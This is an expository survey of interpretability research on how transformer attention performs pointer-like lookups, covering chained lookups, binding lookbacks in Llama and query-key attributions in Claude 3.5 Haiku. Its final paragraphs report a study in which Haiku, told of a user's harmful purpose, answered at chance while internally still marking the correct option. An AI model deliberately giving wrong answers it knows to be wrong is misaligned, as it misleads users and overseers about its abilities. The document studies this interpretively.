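Each load has to wait for the one before it, which supplies its address. In a transformer, all the heads in a layer compute their queries, keys and values from the vectors that enter the layer, so a read that depends on an earlier read has to happen in a later layer. This holds whether the earlier read supplies the address, as in the three loads above, or the value, as in the chain of copies from `b` to `q` to `z`.

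Several proofs make the limit precise for a single layer. *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (2024) proves that a one-layer transformer must be exponentially larger than a two-layer one to do the lookup that an induction head does, where size is the number of heads times the vector length times the bits of precision. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) contains a similar result for applying one function to the output of another. That result applies only when the functions have more possible inputs than the layer has dimensions, and it breaks down for several layers. Adding heads to one layer does not remove the problem. According to *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026), a one-layer model with *k* heads and no MLP cannot follow a chain of *k* + 1 lookups in which each token found is the one to look up next.

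With more layers, the number needed grows more slowly than the chain. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, study the same chained lookups. In the string `baebcabebdea`, the last token is `a`. The previous `a` is followed by `b`, so one lookup gives `b`. The occurrence of `b` before that one is followed by `c`, so two lookups give `c`. They prove that a transformer with one head per layer can do *k* lookups with

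$$L = \lfloor \log_2 k \rfloor + 2$$

layers. The saving comes from doubling. Once every position has found the position one lookup away, each can read the result stored at that position and so learn which position is two lookups away. The next layer makes it four, and the next eight. Eight lookups take five layers this way. One lookup per layer, after a first layer to mark each token with its predecessor, would take nine.

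Training led to a similar solution. Sanford and colleagues trained transformers on texts of 100 tokens with an alphabet of four letters. Four layers were enough for up to 4 lookups, five layers for 8 and six layers for 16, and the attention patterns resembled the intermediate results of the construction. They also show that depth must grow at least logarithmically with the number of lookups if the model is not too wide, assuming a widely held conjecture about parallel computers. The method depends on all positions working at once. To get the same speed-up, a program would have to load from every cell of memory in each round, including cells the chain never visits.

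Wu and colleagues trained their model on chains of at most four steps and tested it on chains of up to 13. It stayed accurate when the answer was not on an early line. Moving the number one step per layer would take at least 13 layers for the longest chains, and the model has 12, so doubling might explain the result. But if the test programs kept the training length of 16 assignments, a 13-step chain starting on line 3 leaves at most one later line for a distractor. The model may therefore have succeeded with a cue that would fail in a program with more distractors.

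The lookups can also retrieve facts from the model's weights instead of from other positions. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained small GPT-2-style models on facts such as "Jennifer's instructor is Robert", and then on questions such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?", without the facts in the text. They replaced the vector at the last token with one from a question that differed in only one intermediate person. Changing the first person in the chain had its largest effect in the first layer, changing the second mattered in layers 2 and 3, and changing later people mattered in later layers, so the model followed the chain in order.

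Yao and colleagues also prove a lower bound on depth. If the attention weights do not depend on the person in the question, then for some sets of facts

$$L \ge \frac{k}{8\,p\,d\,H},$$

where *p* is the number of bits per number, *d* the vector length and *H* the number of heads. The argument is about communication. Everything the final tokens learn about the relations in the question has to pass through the attention heads, and a long enough chain of relations does not fit. For GPT-2 small with 16-bit numbers, the denominator is about 1.2 million, so the bound stays below one layer for any chain in the experiments, which had at most four links. It shows that depth must eventually grow in proportion to the chain, which is consistent with the patching results but does not explain them.

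The order is less regular in large pretrained models. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) reports attempts to decode each person or thing in a chain from the vectors of successive layers of GPT-J, a 28-layer language model. For questions with three links, the final answer first appeared at the last token around layer 5 on average, and the two intermediate answers only around layers 10 and 11. A step-by-step lookup would not produce this order, although the model does not necessarily use every answer that can be decoded from its vectors. The model may have a direct association between the question and the answer, which would be another kind of shortcut.

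A model with too few layers to finish in one pass can write down an intermediate result and read it in a later pass. Sanford and colleagues show that a one-layer transformer must write at least *k* tokens to follow *k* lookups unless it is very large.

### A model that reads one addressed bit

The variable chains test whether a model copies a number along the right lines. A simpler task tests a single indirect load. Two posts from June 2026 on a personal website, queelius.github.io, describe a transformer that receives a string of bits followed by an address and must output the bit at that address. With the memory 01101001 and the address 101 (binary for five), the answer is 0, the bit in cell 5 counting from zero. The companion book to the posts, *inductive biases*, is by its author's description "pedagogical, not new research", and the results deserve modest weight. They are useful here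 because the right location is known exactly.

The address in this task names a place, so a read of cell 5 should stay at cell 5 if the cells swap contents. This makes the task close to `mov eax, [edi]`, although *Attention Is a Learned Pointer Dereference* presents it as content-addressable memory. One layer is not enough because the address bits are spread over several tokens, and the final position does not have them at first. In a two-layer model, the first layer gathers those bits, as an earlier load fills `edi`, and the second layer fetches the stored bit. With a small memory, the attention maps showed both steps clearly.

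The two-layer model failed to learn the task when the memory was larger. Making the model wider or training it longer did not help, but adding a third layer did. Two layers are enough in principle for gathering and fetching, so training may have failed to find a two-layer solution.

The author then tested the deeper model without looking inside it. Flipping the addressed bit changed the output about 99.5% of the time, and flipping any other bit changed it about 0.5% of the time. This test measures the output's value dependence on each cell. It gives strong evidence about the inputs tried, but not a proof about all inputs. For most addresses, however, the final position put little of its attention weight on the addressed cell.

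### What an attention weight leaves out

The two findings are compatible because an attention map shows only a position's weight, while the value dependence on that position is the weight times the change in its value. If a head puts 0.9 of its weight on a position whose value is the same whether the stored bit is 0 or 1, flipping the bit doesn't change the output. If it puts 0.05 on a position whose value is −20 for a 0 and 20 for a 1, flipping the bit changes the output by 2. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) gives a similar example, in which a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 20 contributes twice as much as a weight of 1 on a vector of length 1.

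In the peer-reviewed paper *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) showed that BERT, a trained language model that reads text in both directions, does this. They measured the length of each position's contribution, $\lVert \alpha_{ij} W_{OV} x_j \rVert$, on 992 Wikipedia passages. The separator token that marks the end of each passage received very large attention weights but contributed little, because its transformed vector was short. Its attention weight and the length of its transformed vector had a rank correlation of −0.69, so heads that attended to it most tended to copy least from it. Like the start token in the models of Elhage and colleagues, the separator serves as a resting position for heads with nothing to read.

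For ordinary words the correlation was close to zero (−0.06), and the lengths typically varied by about 22% around their mean. The weight is therefore a fair first estimate of how much a head copies from an ordinary word, but a poor one for separators and punctuation. Frequent words also had shorter vectors than rare words, while their attention weights were no smaller, so BERT reduces the influence of common words in a way that attention maps do not show.

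Length is also a limited measure, because a long vector can be the same for every text, and so carry no information, or it can point in a direction that no later layer reads. Kobayashi and colleagues measured how much a head copies, which is a better guide than the attention weight but still does not show whether the output depends on what the head copies.

An x86 load doesn't separate these quantities. It copies everything at the address into the register, so an analyst who knows the address knows where the result came from. For an attention head, the analyst also needs the values at each position and has to follow the result through other heads and layers, since several may each carry part of it.

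*Attention Weight Is Not Information Flow* used patching to trace the addressed bit through the addressed-bit model. The experiment ran the model on a text with that bit flipped, then restored the original vector at one position and layer at a time to see where this brought back the original answer. The positions that worked formed a path, layer by layer, from the addressed cell to the output. The experiments also refuted two simpler explanations: that one layer refines a lookup begun by earlier layers, and that the heads divide the addresses among themselves. Neither the path nor the flip test identifies a single head that performs the load.

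## Lookbacks in Llama: pointers and addresses made by the model

Wu and colleagues trained their model only on short programs. Models trained on ordinary text face a similar problem whenever a passage mentions several people or things, because they have to keep track of what belongs with what, which researchers call binding. After reading about a green square and a blue circle, for example, a model has to connect each colour to the right shape.

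Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave an early account of how models do this. They intervened on activations and concluded that a model attaches a vector, called a binding ID, to each entity and to its attribute. The square and "green" get one ID and the circle and "blue" get another, so the model can find a shape's colour by matching IDs. Every sufficiently large model they examined from the Pythia and LLaMA families used binding IDs. The IDs lie in a continuous space, and the distance between two of them reflects how well the model can tell them apart.

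### Two copies of one reference

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces how models use such references to answer questions about what the characters in a story believe. In one story, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. Neither knows what the other did. The right answer is "coffee" if the question is what Carla believes the cup contains, and "unknown" if it is what she believes the bottle contains.

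They generated such stories for their dataset, CausalToM, from lists of 103 names, 21 containers and 23 contents. Most smaller models did badly, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct got only 35% of the questions right. Prakash and colleagues therefore studied three models that scored above 80%: Llama-3-70B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The layer numbers below are for Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers and answered 95% of the questions correctly.

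Prakash and colleagues found that Llama makes two copies of a reference. One copy, the address, goes to a token that also holds some information, the payload. The other, the pointer, goes to a later token. An attention head at the later token computes its query from the pointer and the earlier token's key from the address. The query and key match, so the head reads the earlier token and brings the payload forward. They call this a lookback. The copies need not be identical, as long as their dot product is large after the head's query and key matrices transform them.

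In these stories, the references are ordering IDs, which record whether a character, container or drink is the first or second of its kind. Bob, the bottle and beer are each first, and Carla, the cup and coffee are each second. The table follows the question about Carla's cup.

| Token | Layers | What its vector contains |
|---|---|---|
| "Carla" and "cup" in the story | 20–34 | their ordering IDs, "second character" and "second container" |
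| "coffee" | 33–38 | copies of both IDs (the address) and its own ID, "second drink" (the payload) |
| final colon | by 34 | "second character" and "second container", by way of "Carla" and "cup" in the question (the pointer) |
| final colon | 34–52 | "second drink" |
| final colon | from 56 | the word "coffee" |

The model answers the question with two lookbacks. The binding lookback matches "second character" and "second container" with the address at "coffee" and returns "second drink". The answer lookback then uses "second drink" as its pointer, matches it with the same ID at "coffee", and returns the word "coffee". The result of the first read is the address for the second, as in the last two loads of the array program.

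The two reads use different parts of the vector at the same source position. Prakash and colleagues suggest that training would favour this roundabout method because the story comes before the question. The model can store addresses next to anything it may need and build a pointer only when the question arrives.

### Changing the pointer, the address or both

Prakash and colleagues wrote the two lookbacks as a short algorithm and changed one of its variables at a time. They used interchange interventions to make the matching change in the network and checked whether the network then gave the same answer as the algorithm. Each experiment used 80 pairs of stories that the model answered correctly.

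The pointer experiment used a second story in which Carla first fills the cup with tea, and Bob then fills the bottle with water. Both questions ask about Carla's cup. Prakash and colleagues copied the vector at the final colon from the second story into the first. From layer 56 on, the model answered "tea" in every case, so the vector already contained the word. Between layers 34 and 52, it answered "beer", which is the wrong answer to both questions. The copied vector could not have contained "beer", because the word does not occur in the second story. It must have contained the reference "first drink", which leads to beer in the first story.

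To change the address, they used a second story with the same words but the two sentences swapped. They replaced the vector at each drink with the vector for the same drink in the other story, so "beer" now carried the second set of IDs and "coffee" the first. The model's answer changed from "coffee" to "beer", most reliably when they made the replacement in layers 33 to 38. Prakash and colleagues reported in an earlier preprint that this information is held in a 14-dimensional subspace of the model's 8,192-dimensional residual stream.

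They also swapped the IDs at their source, the characters and containers in the story. The answer did not change, because the new IDs reached both the address and the pointer, which still matched. The answer flipped to "beer" only when they froze the vectors at the drinks, so that the address kept its old IDs while the pointer got new ones. Similarly, a program that moves an object in memory has to update every pointer to it, because any pointer it misses will lead to the wrong place.

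The other two models gave similar results. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct also used the same lookbacks for stories with three characters. In BigToM, a more varied set of stories about beliefs, Llama-3-70B-Instruct again held a pointer at the final token in about the same layers, but in a very different subspace, so the directions found on one dataset could not be used to find the pointer on the other.

### Lookbacks and induction heads

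Prakash and colleagues say that a lookback differs fundamentally from an induction head, although both match a mark that an earlier head has left. In the sequence A B C A, a previous-token head copies A to the position of B. The induction head's query comes from the last A, so the model does not have to copy the mark to the reading position, whereas in a lookback it does.

In a lookback, the model copies the reference to both places. The word "Carla" in the question doesn't indicate that she is the second character, so one head has to fetch that information from her earlier mention and another has to carry it to the final colon. A lookback therefore combines the key composition of an induction head with the query composition of the circuit in GPT-2 small.

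As in GPT-2 small, a trace that follows only values would miss the address dependences. It would lead straight to "coffee" and omit every token that identifies the cup as Carla's.

### When one character can see the other

A second version of the stories adds sentences about whether each character can observe the other's actions. If Carla can see Bob, she also knows what is in the bottle. Prakash and colleagues propose that a third lookback links the sentence about visibility to the question.

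Prakash and colleagues patched in activations from a story in which Carla can see Bob and checked whether the model's answer changed from "unknown" to the content of the bottle. Patching the visibility sentence alone worked in layers 10 to 23, and patching the question and answer tokens alone worked after layer 31. Neither patch was enough in the layers between, but patching both sets of tokens together worked from layer 10 on. They attribute the gap to a mismatch between the pointer and the address when only one of them is changed.

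This evidence is weaker than that from the pointer experiment. Patching the visibility sentence and everything after it replaces nearly all the activations that could carry the information, so it would probably succeed under most explanations. The gap might also appear if several heads moved the information gradually across those layers. Prakash and colleagues think the payload is the ordering ID of the character being observed, but say they cannot confirm this using stories with only two characters.

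### Three ways to find a partner

Two or three characters are a small test of a method that relies on their order. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested lists of up to 20 groups, such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie", on nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They distinguish three ways in which a model can find the answer:

- The positional mechanism uses the group's place in the list, as an ordering ID does. For "What does Ann love?", it looks for the food in the second group.
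- The lexical mechanism uses the word in the question. The vector at "pie" contains a copy of "Ann", so a query for "Ann" finds it. This is close to what an induction head does.
- The reflexive mechanism uses a reference to the answer itself, which the model stores at another word in the group.

The reflexive mechanism is necessary because attention cannot read later tokens. In "Tim loves tea", the vector at "Tim" cannot contain information about "tea", which comes later. To answer "Who loves tea?", the model therefore stores a reference to Tim at "tea". Attention copies this reference to the "tea" in the question and then to the final position, where it becomes a query that matches "Tim". Of the three mechanisms, this one is most like a pointer that a program keeps in memory and loads before using.

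Attention-blocking experiments support this account. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues blocked the word in the question from attending to its earlier mention and the token after it in layers 8 to 12, accuracy fell to 6% on questions that need the reflexive mechanism. On questions that the lexical mechanism can answer, the model was right 90% of the time even when the word in the question could not attend to any of the listed items in any layer.

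To see which mechanism a model was using, they paired texts for which the three would give different answers:

| Group | Original text | Second text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| 2 | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| 3 | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |

They then copied the last token's vector from the second text into the original, at the last layer before the model retrieves the answer. The model should answer "jam" if the vector means "group 2", "ale" if it means "whatever goes with Ann", and "pie" if it refers directly to "pie".

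The model might also have answered "pie" because the vector already contained the word. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore changed the second text so that its answer was "cod", which does not occur in the original. The model did not answer "cod" when they patched this layer, but it did when they patched the next one. The earlier vector thus held a reference to something missing from the original text, like a pointer to freed memory. When they removed the word that the lexical or reflexive signal referred to, the model used the positional mechanism instead.

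### What changes with longer lists

With 20 groups, the positional mechanism controlled the answer by itself only near the start and end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for about 20% of the answers. Many of the other answers came from groups close to the one that the positional signal indicated, and matched neither the lexical nor the reflexive mechanism's choice.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues repeated the experiment with every list length from 3 to 20 in two of the models. As the list grew, the positional mechanism remained effective for the first and last groups but became less effective for the middle ones. Longer lists also make longer texts, so they added filler sentences to the shorter lists to match the length of the longest. The pattern hardly changed, which suggests that the number of groups matters more than the number of tokens.

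The lexical and reflexive mechanisms take over in the middle. Which of them does more of the work depends on where the answer is in its group. Gur-Arieh and colleagues measured this by fitting a formula to the scores that gemma-2-2b-it, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, gave to each group's candidate answer after patching:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}\big(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2\big) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_R\}.$$

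Here $Y_i$ is the score of the answer in group $i$, and $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive signals indicate. The positional signal is a bell curve centred on $i_P$, with a width $\sigma$ that depends on the place in the list. The lexical and reflexive signals each add to the score of only one group. The table compares the formula's predictions with the model's output probabilities on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means they are identical.

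| Signals in the formula | Answer first in its group | Answer in the middle | Answer last |
|---|---|---|---|
| all three | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| without positional | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| without lexical | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| without reflexive | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| positional only, with no spread | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |

Leaving out the lexical signal does little harm when the answer comes first in its group, and leaving out the reflexive signal does little harm when the answer comes last. This is consistent with the rule that attention only looks back. The last row represents the earlier view that models use position alone. It fits worse on average than assuming every group is equally likely, which scores 0.50.

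The balance also shifts with distance. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues put up to 500 filler tokens between groups, the lexical mechanism weakened and the positional one became less precise. With 10,000 filler tokens in total, the position signal almost disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first group. They suggest this may help explain why models often overlook information in the middle of long texts.

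Prakash and colleagues studied only short lists and questions whose answer comes last in its group. Their two lookbacks are therefore a good description of the case where position works best, but not of long lists.

### Separating the signals inside one head

These experiments patch the whole vector at a token, so they do not show how a single head's query and key represent each signal. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, find the directions for one signal by comparing two kinds of query-key pair. In one kind, the key matches the query on the signal of interest. In the other it does not, while everything else stays as similar as possible. They average the matrix $q k^\top$ over many examples of each kind and subtract:

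$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\big[q\,k_{+}^\top\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[q\,k_{-}^\top\big].$$

For example, suppose queries and keys have two dimensions. The first holds the order and the second the word, each as 1 or −1, and each value is equally likely. Let a query be $(a, b)$, a key that matches it on both be $(a, b)$, and a key that matches only on the word be $(-a, b)$. The averages are

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

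The word contributes equally to both averages and cancels out, so only the order remains. A singular value decomposition of $\Delta C$ then gives the directions that hold the signal in queries and in keys, and the number of sizeable singular values is the number of dimensions the signal occupies. Franco and Crovella applied the same decomposition to a head's weights. Their method needs no matched pairs and, unlike that of Lee and colleagues, no signal chosen in advance, but the analyst must then find out what each direction means.

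Lee and colleagues tested the method on small attention heads that they had trained to match two hidden variables. It recovered the number of dimensions of each variable when the head had enough dimensions for both. When the head had too few, it packed the variables into shared dimensions, and the method gave the wrong counts. The researchers do not know how often this happens in large models.

In Llama 3.1-8B Instruct, they first examined heads that pick out the items of a requested category from a list, such as the fruits. Each of five categories took up a single dimension. They swapped the parts of two items' keys, such as a fruit's and an animal's, that lie in the five-dimensional space these dimensions span. Much of the attention moved to the item from the wrong category, far more than after a swap in five random dimensions. Some did not move, so these heads also use signals that the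 method had not found.

The binding prompts listed nine objects in labelled boxes and asked which box held a particular one. Lee and colleagues selected nine heads that attended to the right box at least 30% of the time. To isolate order, they compared the box in the same place as the requested object with the other boxes. To isolate the word, they changed the object in the question and compared the original object's box with the new object's box. Order usually took up two or three dimensions, and the word took up nine or ten. These numbers did not appear to depend on how many objects the prompts listed.

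They then swapped the keys of the right box and a random one, within these dimensions only. Swapping either signal moved some of the attention to the wrong box, and swapping both moved most of it. Swapping the same number of random dimensions had almost no effect. Since scores are linear in the query, Lee and colleagues also divided each box's score into parts due to order, the word and a remainder. In one example, a head gave some score to Box B because of its order and to Box A because of its word, though both boxes were wrong.

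### When two addresses are nearly the same

If the ordering IDs use only two or three dimensions however long the list is, they have to get closer together as the list grows. As an invented example, suppose a head represents places in the list as evenly spaced directions along a half circle, and a perfect match scores 20. Any other place scores 20 times the cosine of the angle between its direction and the matching one.

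| Groups in the list | Angle between neighbours | Weight on the right group, middle of list | Weight on the right group, either end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45° | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 20° | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| 20 | 9.5° | 0.29 | 0.45 |

With 20 groups, a head looking up a middle group gives it a weight of 0.29 and each of its neighbours 0.22, so the head mostly returns a mixture of several payloads. Lookups at the ends work better because those groups have neighbours on only one side. Multiplying all the scores by ten would raise the middle group's weight from 0.29 to 0.88, so crowding affects a head with longer queries and keys less.

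The measurements of Gur-Arieh and colleagues are consistent with models arranging places along a half circle, though nobody has shown that they do. After patching, the model's wrong answers clustered around the group that the positional signal indicated and became rarer with distance from it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also trained classifiers to identify a group's place from the model's activations. The classifiers easily separated the first and last groups, but the middle groups overlapped, and more so in longer lists. Feng and Steinhardt also found that a model's ability to distinguish binding IDs depends on distance, which fits the same arrangement.

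These confusions come from runs in which the researchers made the signals disagree. When the positional signal indicated the same group as the lexical or reflexive one, gemma-2-2b-it answered correctly almost every time. In the blocking experiments, accuracy before any intervention was 98%. So crowded ordering IDs seldom cause errors by themselves in these tasks, because a sharper signal usually corrects them.

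Two similar addresses in a transformer resemble two pointers that may alias, because someone tracing information cannot assign a read to a single source. But aliasing in a program means that two pointers lead to one location, while in the transformer one pointer leads to two locations. The uncertainty in a program also comes from the analysis. If value-set analysis cannot determine whether a load reads `x` or `y`, the processor still reads only one of them on each run, whereas an attention head with two nearly equal matches reads both. The closest equivalent in x86 code is a misaligned load, which mixes bytes of two variables. Exact addresses are also either equal or not, while two keys can overlap to varying degrees, depending on the query.

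A program also has no counterpart to the lexical and reflexive signals. If `edi` holds a wrong address, the processor does not check it against another description of the intended location. A transformer can combine several partial descriptions of one source in a single query, so an analyst who decodes only the ordering ID may predict the wrong read even if the decoding is correct.

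## Why Claude 3.5 Haiku attends where it does: query-key attributions

Each experiment on Llama tested a hypothesis the researchers already had. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that instead starts from a prompt and lists the features that made a head read where it did. Anthropic's interpretability team applied it to the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model. The method extends the team's earlier attribution graphs, in which the nodes are the features active on one prompt and each edge measures how much one feature contributes to a later one.

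### Attention patterns as constants

The first attribution graphs used the attention weights from one run of the model as fixed numbers. This makes the heads linear, as in the thought experiment of Elhage and colleagues, so each feature's influence on another can be divided into exact shares.

The equivalent for a program would be to log every address it used on one run and write those addresses into the instructions as constants. In the array program, `mov eax, [edi]` would become a load from the fixed location of `a[0]`. A trace of the result would still include the store that supplied the 0, but not the instructions that computed the addresses.

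Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original attribution graph has a strong edge from features on the first "Sally" directly to the output "Sally". It shows that the model copied the name, but not why it read that token rather than another. Kamath and colleagues say that for many prompts this gap makes the graphs useless. In an earlier progress report, *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues called the formation of attention patterns the core remaining problem. They noted that when a model answers a multiple-choice question, all the interesting logic is in choosing which option to attend to.

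### The score as a sum over pairs of features

An attention score is bilinear in the residual stream vectors at the reading and source positions, meaning that it is linear in each vector when the other stays fixed. Kamath and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at each layer and used them to write each vector as a sum:

$$x_i = \sum_a f_a(i)\, d_a + \beta + \varepsilon_i .$$

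Here $d_a$ is the direction of feature $a$, and $f_a(i)$ is its strength at position $i$, which is zero for most features. The bias $\beta$ is the same for every text, and the error $\varepsilon_i$ is the part of the vector that the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Substituting these sums into the score and multiplying out gives

$$s_{ij} = x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j = \sum_{a,c} f_a(i)\, f_c(j)\; d_a^\top W_{QK}\, d_c \;+\; \text{terms containing } \beta \text{ or } \varepsilon .$$

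Each term is the QK attribution of one pair, which has one member at the reading position (the query side) and one at the source position (the key side). A positive term raises the score and a negative one lowers it. A term that pairs the query-side bias with a key-side feature shows that the head tends to attend to that feature whatever is at the reading position. If the model normalises the vectors first, Kamath and colleagues replace that step with a linear approximation.

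Suppose, with invented numbers, that three terms make up a head's score for reading "Sally" from the second "Aunt":

| Query side, at the second "Aunt" | Key side, at "Sally" | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|
| "aunt or uncle" feature | "name of an aunt or uncle" feature | 6 |
| bias | "first name" feature | 2.5 |
| error | all components | −0.5 |

"Sally" has a score of 8. If each of the 13 other tokens in the prompt scores 0, "Sally" gets a weight of 0.996. Without the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature, its score is 2 and its weight is 0.36.

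The factor $d_a^\top W_{QK}\, d_c$ depends only on the trained weights. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) derives the same expansion without the error terms and treats the table of these factors as a head's built-in preferences, which the feature strengths turn into scores on a particular text. This is the vocabulary table of the attention-only models with features in place of tokens. The original table does not work in models with MLP layers, but features avoid that problem because they describe the vector entering the head's layer, which already includes the effects of earlier MLPs. However, the attribution reaches back only one step, so the analyst still has to find out what produced each feature.

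If 100 features are active at each position, one head has 10,000 feature pairs for a single source position. Kamath and colleagues sort the terms by size and inspect the largest.

### Head loadings

To use these lists, an analyst has to know which heads to look at. In the earlier graphs, an edge could connect features many layers apart, and it added up every route through the heads in between. In a model with 12 heads per layer, information can pass through one of the 12 or skip them all at each layer. Across five layers, that gives 13⁵, or about 371,000, routes, not counting the different positions a route can pass through.

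Kamath and colleagues avoid this by placing features at every layer and drawing edges only between adjacent layers. No edge can then contain a chain of heads, although several heads in the same layer may share one. The head loading of head $h$ is its share of an edge from source feature $s$ at position $j$ to target feature $t$ at position $i$:

$$\text{loading}_h = f_s(j)\, f_t(i)\,\big(d_t^\top W_{OV}^{h}\, d_s\big)\,\alpha^{h}_{ij} .$$

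The factor in brackets measures how strongly the head's OV circuit turns the source feature into the target feature, and $\alpha^{h}_{ij}$ is the head's attention weight. Suppose both feature strengths are 1. A head with an OV factor of 0.5 and an attention weight of 0.9 has a loading of 0.45. A head with an OV factor of 2 and a weight of 0.01 has a loading of only 0.02, because it hardly reads that position. The analyst would look up the first head's QK attributions to see where its weight came from, since the loading describes only the value dependence with the weights frozen.

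There is some reason to expect several heads to contribute to a single edge. Jermyn and colleagues trained a replacement for an attention layer in which each feature could use any mixture of the layer's heads. When they restricted each feature to a single head, the replacement usually needed two to four times as many active features to be equally accurate. They took this as moderate evidence that models spread some attention behaviours over several heads.

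Cutting the chains at every layer has a drawback. The earlier graphs replaced the MLP layers with transcoders, networks of sparse features that keep attributions linear. Attributions between residual stream features have to pass through the original MLPs, so the edges in these graphs may hold only for the prompt being studied. Kamath and colleagues accepted this because two alternatives they tried accumulated errors across layers until the error terms dominated the attributions.

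Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, tested graphs between autoencoders at adjacent layers of Pythia-70M, a small open model. When Li set one feature to zero, the graph's prediction of the change in the next layer's features had a median relative error of 0.739. The graph treated the set of active features as fixed, but some features switched on or off. Recomputing which features were active cut the error to 0.121 but made predictions of the model's output on a grammar task less accurate. The result covers only one pair of autoencoders, and Li's edges run through the autoencoders' encoders, unlike those of Kamath and colleagues. It is still a reason to check a graph by intervening on the model.

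### Aunt Sally

The edges that carry "Sally" to the second "Aunt" run through a small set of heads. Their QK attributions combine two rules, one that matches any name and one that specifically matches the name of an aunt or uncle.

To test this, Kamath and colleagues selected the heads with high loadings on these edges and scaled the "name of aunt/uncle" features on the "Sally" token only inside those heads' QK circuits, so the values at the token did not change. When they removed the features, the model stopped copying and predicted generic names for an aunt. "Sally" was still available to copy, but the heads no longer selected it. In the experiment with family histories, the researchers did the reverse, leaving the keys alone and replacing the values.

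The features on "Sally" must come from an earlier read, because the token doesn't indicate that Sally is an aunt. Most edges from the first "Aunt" to "Sally" connect an "Aunt" feature to a "last token was Aunt" feature, and the same few heads carry nearly all the strong edges. These heads' attention scores come mainly from "first name" features on the query side and, on the key side, "title preceding a name" features, which are active on words such as "Aunt" and "Mr.".

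In the attention-only models, the head that did this job looked one token back. These heads also match on content, but content can't fully explain where they attend. If a text mentions several people with titles, each name should go with the title right before it, but the content terms alone don't favor the nearest title. Kamath and colleagues left the effect of position for future work. In models with rotary position encoding, part of the score comes from position information that is not in the residual stream.

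A variant shows that one score can combine independent matches. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Mary Sue", the model completes a later "Aunt Mary" with "Sue". Query-side "Mary" features interact with key-side "token after Mary" features, and "name of aunt/uncle" features interact with each other. The cross terms, such as "Mary" with "name of aunt/uncle", are weak. With invented strengths, the table of interactions is

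$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

A single matching rule would produce a rank-1 table, in which every row is a multiple of the same row. This table has rank 2, so the head performs at least two separate comparisons and adds the results. Kamath and colleagues call even this a dramatic oversimplification, since several other kinds of interaction also contribute.

The match can also be looser than in these examples. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), which presents a tool for exploring attention heads, describes a head in Haiku that attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream" in a poem. The largest QK attribution comes from a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line on the query side and a feature for a line break after an "ee" sound on the key side. The head copies the line break exactly as an ordinary induction head would, so only its addressing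 rule is approximate.

### The correct answer in a list

In the second example, Haiku is asked what year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, and answers "B". The original graph showed only an edge from "B" to the output. In the new analysis, the heads on the relevant edges attend to positions with a "correct answer" feature. Part of the attention score comes from the query-side bias, so these heads attend more to correct answers in any context. A query-side feature that is active when the model is about to answer a multiple-choice question adds to the score.

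A program could do the same by setting a flag on one record and then searching the list for that flag, without using the question in the search. Kamath and colleagues tested the model's equivalent of the flag, its "correct answer" features, by changing them on the tokens from the start of one answer's content to the start of the next one's. They weakened the features on the 1945 option, and in two further experiments they also added them to the 1776 or 1865 option. They report that the experiments validated the mechanism.

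It is harder to explain how the model determines that 1945 is correct. The graph suggests that the feature combines "1945", in the context of the end of the war, with features for "end of World War 2" in the question. Error terms hide the inputs from other tokens, so the trace stops there.

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Goel, Gurnee and colleagues used the same kind of analysis to find out why Haiku gives wrong answers when a user announces a harmful purpose. They ask readers to treat the work as preliminary. Haiku scored 100% on 129 two-option questions, but its accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance, when a statement of harmful intent came before each question.

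The "correct answer" feature was still more active on the right option in about 93% of cases, so the model usually still identified it. But the statement changed what attention read, because it activated a "refuse and redirect" feature on the query side that interacted negatively with "harm detection" features on the key side. In one of the heads that select the answer, this interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average of 1,000 random feature pairs. The two options then received similar amounts of attention, and the wrong one often got slightly more.

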